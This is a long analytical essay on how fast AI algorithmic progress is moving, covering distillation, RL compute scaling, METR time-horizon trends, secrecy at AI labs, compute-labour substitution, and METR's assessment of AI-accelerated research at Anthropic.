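Distillation gives feedback on every token, because the weaker model learns from a stronger model's full answers. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6%. This is a large gain for developers behind the frontier and for companies that want a cheap version of their own best model, but distillation does not directly improve frontier models.

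Better training tasks are the most direct way to add skills. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their mathematics problems, the Qwen model improved at programming but not at everything else. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, since it had little left to learn from them. Companies say much less about their own training tasks. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that it greatly increased the training compute for coding and made the training environments more varied. Because Meta made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement in Muse Spark 1.2.

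Reinforcement learning and post-training probably have the most room to improve on work that no program can check, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of such work. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR did rate the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but ratings like these are too coarse to convert into a compute saving.

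The gap also appears in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons at an 80% success rate and found that those estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in the tasks explain some of this, and Naam is arguing against short timelines. Still, a gap this large means a developer who learned to train on messy, hard-to-check work could make large gains without making the model better at exams.

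### Was the recent speed a one-off?

Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could multiply that amount without raising their total costs much. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord argues in a second essay from 2025, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that this cheap expansion was nearly over.

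The cost of another tenfold increase depends on how large reinforcement learning already is.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09x |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached 100% by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and might manage one more cheap tenfold increase.

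He also argues that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. According to OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. A later chart that included o3 showed a similar slope, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. If compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute, at about 5x a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years.

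The 10,000x figure is a weaker basis for a forecast than the arithmetic of costs, which is hard to dispute. It comes from OpenAI's charts of one exam, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart. It also assumes that methods stay the same. On Khatri and colleagues' curve, when B is 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only 4 times as much compute. After that, a developer needs a higher ceiling more than a longer run. The two results concern different models and tests, so neither refutes the other, but they suggest that the slope of a single chart is a poor guide to what a better recipe could do.

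A blog post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, turned the argument into a forecast that outsiders can check. It attributed much of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to the growth of reinforcement learning. Its best guess was that the pace would slow in 2026 and 2027 as that growth became expensive. In one projection, time horizons would be doubling every seven months again by the end of 2026. Even then, two years at the faster pace would have left models with time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. Models would stay about two years ahead of that trend, but progress would return to its earlier pace.

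### What time horizons show so far

The slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. In January, METR had estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, after a change of tasks lowered the figure from 109. The two 2026 estimates use different sets of tasks, so the difference between them could mean a mild slowdown or none. Both are much shorter than the older trend's doubling time of seven months, or about 210 days.

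However, a trend fitted over several years is slow to show a recent change. Suppose METR tested models released at even intervals from January 2024 to November 2026, and time horizons doubled every 3.5 months until the pace halved. If the pace halved in January 2026, a straight line through all the results would give a doubling time of about 4.0 months. If it halved in July 2026, the line would give 3.6 months, which is what METR reported. The November figure is therefore moderate evidence against a sharp slowdown early in 2026, but almost no evidence about the second half of the year.

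The time horizons themselves are more consistent with a slowdown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. A year after Opus 4.5, the best public models reached up to 27 hours. That rise implies a doubling about every five months, roughly midway between the fast and slow trends. But the 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this comparison deserves less weight than METR's fitted trend.

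Two reanalyses support using the trend rather than individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while one plausible kind of error could more than double or halve the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress while models were passing through that range, but the best models had reached about an hour by March 2025, so it can't explain their growth since then.

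Commenters on the early 2026 post thought that growth in 80% time horizons had already slowed to its old rate after o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, so the apparent slowdown was probably noise in a few recent results. However, a slowdown at higher success rates is what one would expect if models were becoming more capable on long tasks without becoming reliable at them.

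A steady pace also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is still improving at its old rate, because larger pretraining runs, longer reasoning and AI systems' own contribution to research could have made up for a slowdown. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that METR thinks factors other than AI labour probably helped progress speed up in late 2025, but Anthropic had METR remove the details. The prediction that cheap expansion would end is still probably right, but the prediction that overall progress would fall back to its old rate in 2026 looks doubtful, because developers seem to have found other gains soon enough to replace most of what they lost.

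Companies publish very little about how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning or how performance rises with it. Outsiders could settle much of this question with those figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Open research is on a far smaller scale. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, which the 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 could supply in half an hour.

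## Does secrecy at AI labs slow the whole field?

AI companies used to tell outsiders much more about their systems. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data and compute. OpenAI left all three out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

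Google DeepMind has since tightened its rules too. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind has also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, so some of what it withholds would not help a rival build a better model. All three articles rely on the Financial Times' interviews.

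DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, and the number of AI papers across the field keeps rising. But a paper on a minor benchmark adds as much to these counts as one on a training method that halves the compute needed. The Transformer and the Chinchilla balance, the two advances behind most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study, came from Google and DeepMind, and keeping them secret would barely have changed the number of papers. Frontier companies do still publish some efficiency research, and *The Closing Window* cites recent papers on training one model across several clusters.

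### Slower progress, longer leads and missing data

Secrecy could affect a forecast in three ways. Labs may repeat one another's work, which would lower the field's average pace. The leading lab may keep its lead for longer, even if it moves no faster. Outsiders may also lose the figures they need to measure progress.

To see how repeated work slows progress, suppose four equal labs each find three improvements a year, and each improvement raises efficiency 1.1x. If the labs share everything immediately, none has to repeat another's work, and each gains 12 improvements a year. If they share half, each gains its own three and half of the other nine, for a total of 7.5.

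| Share of findings disclosed | Improvements each lab gains in a year | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 3.1x |
| Half | 7.5 | 2.0x |
| None | 3 | 1.3x |

With no sharing, each lab spends much of the following years rediscovering what other labs have already found. The example exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that secrets never leak. If every secret leaked after six months, and the labs never worked on the same problem, each would again gain 12 improvements a year but stay about 1.5x behind the level that full sharing would have reached. Progress stays slower only if labs keep duplicating work or keep some methods secret for good. If a third of the 12 discoveries were duplicates, for instance, progress would be 2.1x a year even after everything leaked.

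A longer lead affects who has the best methods more than how good those methods are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) forecasts how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assuming that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. It acknowledges that secret methods could slow this catch-up substantially, but its long-run conclusion still holds as long as some progress is shared.

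The loss of data is the easiest of the three to document. Epoch AI lists a training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, but gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without one, nobody outside the company can divide a model's improvement between compute and algorithms, and researchers who need a number have to use guesses. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, based partly on a third-party estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model whose developer was known for huge training runs. The study finds the same broad pattern without the 16 models that have such estimates, but excluding them also removes most of the frontier models that the question is about. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's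 internal evidence, could not publish most of what it found useful.

### How ideas still get out

Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (August 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers and had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind's stricter publication rules were evidently not enough to protect its position.

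Labs can also rebuild a method once they know it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind published the details, a small academic team knew only the outline of the design. Within seven months, it had a system that scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original, using roughly half the training compute. Several labs, including DeepSeek, followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

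Developers who can't work out a method can sometimes copy its results by distilling a rival's model. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI converts to about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that such copying reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, though less than tenfold. Distillation works only while rivals can use the model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release.

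The most complete disclosures now come from companies that release their models' weights, most of them Chinese. Any lab can try the designs in DeepSeek's technical reports, including the American labs that publish little in return. But these companies can change their policies. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta moved away from open releases after arguing for them in 2024. Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek released R1.

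All of these routes take work. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to if they could adopt finished methods from frontier labs.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between open and closed models is a rough measure of how quickly methods spread. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of May 2026, it had averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this a slight widening, but a one-month change is weak evidence that methods are spreading more slowly.

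The lag is longer on other tests. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure is probably closer to the real gap in general ability. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. Only ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The difference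 between public and private results helps explain how a model could match the leaders on key benchmarks so soon after that estimate.

Any average also depends on when someone measures it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a new kind of training, and the others then reverse-engineer it and close the gap. An estimate made just after a jump will look much worse for open models than one made a year later.

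Part of the lag comes from a shortage of chips rather than ideas. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored within two ECI points of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. So Moonshot had either obtained or found substitutes for most of the methods that mattered for these benchmarks, possibly with some help from other models' outputs. However, this comparison starts from GPT-5's release, and OpenAI must have had the methods for some time before then.

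### Evidence from patents and a programming contest

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors of more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, to keep their inventions secret. It lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affects later research. He compared how often later patents cited the secret patents with how often they cited others of the same type and year.

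Among companies and inventors outside the government's war research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Gross found no such difference for the programme's contractors, who could ask for permission to disclose secret inventions, especially to military suppliers. Most of the missing citations were from patents filed three to four years later, and the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions rather than a permanent loss of the ideas. That resembles the fixed loss from a delay in the four-lab example. But the wartime orders also stopped many inventors from selling their inventions, whereas an AI lab can use a secret method immediately.

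A 1999 US law provides a cleaner, peacetime test of disclosure. Under it, the patent office began to publish most applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, whose publication dates did not change. CEPR's summary, *Patent publication and innovation*, reports that citations rose by nearly 15%, the first citation came 25% sooner, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies duplicated less work. Hegde and colleagues also found that companies more exposed to the change raised their research spending by 4%. Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, studied the same law and found that companies spent less on research after it. Both effects are plausible, since a company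 gains from its rivals' disclosures and loses from its own.

*"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the experiment closest to AI research. It randomly divided 733 programmers into groups and gave them two weeks to write an algorithm for analysing gene sequences. In one group, everyone could see each program as soon as it was submitted, and programmers earned money when others built on theirs. In another, the programmers worked in secret.

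| | Shared | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who submitted anything | 33 | 46 |
| Hours worked by each, on average | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Programs submitted | 99 | 319 |
| Different approaches tried | 19 | 27 |
| Best score | 100 | 71 |

The sharing group did about half as much work in total and got a better result, but it explored fewer ideas. The study had only one group of each kind, so luck may have affected the scores. Boudreau and Lakhani conclude that early sharing helps most when people already know an approach that works, and that secrecy may be better when nobody does. By that reasoning, AI labs lose more by hiding refinements to the Transformer than by separately searching for its replacement.

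### The case for secrecy

Labs pay for research partly because it puts them ahead. If rivals received every result on the same day, a lab could save the money and wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a version of this argument with a mathematical model in which competing labs choose how much of their compute to spend on research. When the labs share everything, they slow down to the pace they would choose under a common agreement, because research no longer gives them a lead and each lab bears the full danger that its research adds. The paper presents this slowdown as a benefit of openness, but it also implies that secrecy speeds up research. The model leaves out revenue from customers, and the paper notes that real releases are late and partial.

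The argument is sound in principle, and the programming contest supports the claim that people work less when they have to share, but what matters is how much less. In the four-lab example, moving from half to full sharing raises each lab's yearly gain from 7.5 improvements to 12, so labs would have to cut their research by more than 37.5% to cancel the benefit. The programmers cut their work by about half and still did better, though they were competing for only a few thousand dollars. AI labs may react more strongly than patent holders, because a patent holder keeps exclusive rights to an invention after disclosing it, while a lab that publishes a training method usually gives up exclusive use of it.

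### How large could the slowdown be?

Nobody has directly estimated how much secrecy slows algorithmic progress in AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* comes closest, with a regression that separates the effect of methods shared across the field from that of methods specific to one developer. Shared methods made models from late 2023 to mid-2024 about 7.8x as efficient as those of the year before. For models from mid-2024 to early 2025, the figure was 7.5x against the same baseline, so shared progress appears to have stopped just as labs were becoming more secretive. This evidence is weak because either figure could be off by a factor of two or more, and the study excludes reasoning models, the main advance of the later period.

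Jones's research equation gives another way to estimate the effect of secrecy. Suppose secrecy permanently halved the progress that a given amount of research produces, while research input kept tripling every year. Progress would slow at first. But improvements get harder to find as labs find more of them, so the difficulty would also rise more slowly, and progress would return to its old rate of 3x a year. The field would end up permanently behind, by about eight months if λ and β are both 1 and about 19 months if both are 0.4. Halving is probably a pessimistic assumption, because labs have quickly reproduced one another's main advances. The estimate also leaves out any extra research that secrecy encourages.

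Forecasters who extend the trend since 2023 should not subtract this delay, because the trend already reflects several years of secrecy. An adjustment makes sense only if openness changes again. The most likely causes are Chinese developers closing their best models, or governments restricting publication to keep efficient methods from dangerous users. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may need to impose such restrictions. Either change would probably slow other developers well before it slowed the leading ones.

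## Does algorithmic progress depend on growing computing power?

Algorithmic progress depends on computing power in two ways. Researchers use it to test ideas, and some of the methods they find improve results only in larger training runs. Computing power has grown so quickly that forecasters could mostly ignore both needs. If its growth slows, researchers may find fewer improvements, and each one may bring a smaller gain.

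### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10% of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

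Two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

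Such heavy spending shows that companies value experiments, but progress might continue without more of them if companies had better researchers, or more researchers, who could learn more from each one.

### Ten times the labour, the same compute

Suppose AI systems gave a laboratory ten times as much research labour while its experiment compute stayed the same. Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

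R = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research input, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all set to 1 at the start. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, R = √(K · L), and ten times the labour with compute unchanged gives √10, or 3.2x the research input. When σ is 0.5, it becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), and the same increase in labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8x. In that case, no amount of extra labour can raise research input above 2x.

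| Elasticity σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

If the elasticity σ is below 1, the speedup is limited to 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, at σ = 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make algorithmic progress about 30 times faster. It also quotes Epoch AI's remark that no good estimate of σ exists.

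The weights on labour and compute also matter. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight, so in a Cobb–Douglas function ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the research input. Extra labour without extra compute then yields a third of the usual return, which would cut their estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

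The six researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal poll expected algorithmic progress to depend less on compute than the equal-weight formula implies. Their median estimate was that progress would continue at 60% of its usual speed with a tenth of the compute, while the formula gives 32% at an elasticity of 1 and 18% at 0.5.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from companies' choices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should respond by using far more compute per employee.

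Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. When they measured research compute in FLOP, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and compute, which makes the two good substitutes. At that value, if researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee.

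They then counted experiments instead of FLOP. Researchers may have to test an idea at close to the size of the best models, and such a test needs more compute every year. They therefore divided research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. If both triple, a laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

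Neither result is solid. Companies don't publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter, because the regression uses only changes over time. But holding the fraction constant also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that number is what the second version is about. In the first version, a different method of pricing compute lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89.

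One argument for the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if FLOP were the right measure. However, the research compute figures are simply a third of the training figures, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier models.

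Researchers can test more ideas with the same compute by using small runs. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size reliably predict results at full scale, the compute for one frontier run is enough for a thousand tests. But if frontier runs keep growing, the tests have to grow with them unless researchers get better at extrapolating. Small tests can also mislead, as Khatri and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

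### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much the researchers discover. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and run controlled comparisons to measure how much past progress came from data. They admit that a test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

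Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. A company could run an experiment that varies AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour is probably too small a change to be informative. In the equal-weight formula, it gives 1.33x the research input at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41x at 1 and 1.46x at 2, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A hundred times the labour would give 2x, 10x and 30x. Only AI labour can increase that much at a reasonable cost, so the first option looks more useful, although AI researchers also need chips that could otherwise run experiments.

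### Methods that need larger training runs

Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer raise efficiency much less in small training runs than in large ones. Forethought used the results of Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress with and without growth in compute. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, or about 3.3x a year. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. The rate at constant compute depends on the amount of compute chosen.

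An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues considers an extreme case. Forecasters usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 changes nothing, because capability can't exceed T². If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. A forecaster using the ordinary formula would divide capability by T and conclude that efficiency had doubled, even though nobody had discovered anything new.

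Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason this may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected large runs. A company with a fixed amount of compute would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academic researchers already do. The history of a period in which compute grew quickly can't show how well that search would go.

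Forethought adds that scale dependence could raise a forecast as well as lower it. Larger training runs may make possible new kinds of improvement that could be bigger or more numerous than past ones. Larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin.

The answer affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. Some of these would also restrict algorithmic research, because otherwise a capped run would become more capable every year. Over five years, progress of 3x a year would make a capped run 243 times as effective, while doubling every 13 months would make it about 25 times as effective. A cap alone might therefore remain effective for longer than its designers expect. Restricting research while training runs keep growing would work less well, because larger runs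 would keep revealing new improvements. These conclusions assume that post-training progress also depends on scale. Forethought thinks this likely, since reinforcement learning works poorly in small models, but has no direct measurement.

### Does frequent measurement remove the problem?

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says that the strength of the effect depends on how a company measures progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records a 3.3x gain. Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP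 to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. Davidson guesses that companies actually compare their methods every few months. Compute growing 3x a year rises only 1.3x in three months, so larger runs can't inflate the result much. The Transformer and other older inventions don't distort the comparison either, because their growing advantage is already part of the previous methods' scaling curve. He concludes that scale dependence would slow progress only slightly if compute were fixed.

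That is a good answer for companies' internal figures if they measure progress as he supposes, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether they do. It is a weaker defence of the public 3x estimate, because that estimate spans more than a decade of growing training runs. Frequent measurement also can't show whether researchers would keep finding new methods at the same rate if training runs stopped growing.

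### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They used the research equation with experiment compute as the only input, so efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute when growth is steady. They also assumed that time horizons rise as a fixed power of effective compute.

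To check the second assumption, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods stay nearly the same. Each doubling of training compute brought about 0.45 doublings of the time horizon. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it flattened somewhat among the largest models. If training and experiment compute grow together,

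growth rate of time horizon = 0.45 · (1 + r) · growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. The delay at 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because models have further to go and more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. Allowing for the flattening among large models would lengthen the delays further, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

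The forecast assumes that neither human nor AI labour can make up for missing experiments. Counting human researchers changes the forecast little because their number grows slowly. Halving compute growth then reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could grow much faster. Under Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute, if experiment compute grew 1.9x a year instead of 3.7x, effective labour would have to grow 8.5x a year instead of 2.3x to keep research input rising at the same rate. AI labour might grow enough to achieve that for a while. But if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, no amount of labour would be enough.

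Events since the forecast suggest that time horizons don't follow compute so closely. The forecast assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but METR now reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. For compute alone to explain the difference, its growth would have had to increase from about 4.5x a year to roughly 20x. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose only from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Expanded reinforcement learning probably explains part of the speedup, and AI's help with research may explain some too.

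The faster pace also makes the projected slowdown less important for the nearest milestones. If 50% horizons keep doubling at that rate from 27 hours in November 2026, they will reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, before the slowdown begins. Even if the 80% horizon is only a tenth as long, it would reach that length in the second half of 2028.

Compute growth had not slowed by 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that continued scaling would require the world to build computing capacity faster, when capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. A compute slowdown is therefore much more likely to affect forecasts for the 2030s than forecasts for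 2027.

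## Is AI already speeding up algorithmic research?

Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, and growth in the company's training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The most obvious possible explanation is AI, which now writes most of the company's code and runs many of its experiments. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

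### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

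The main published measurement, by METR, uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The data include models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most employees could first use them. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other ways of analysing the data, such as different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of them fit about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too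 low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. They based this judgement partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

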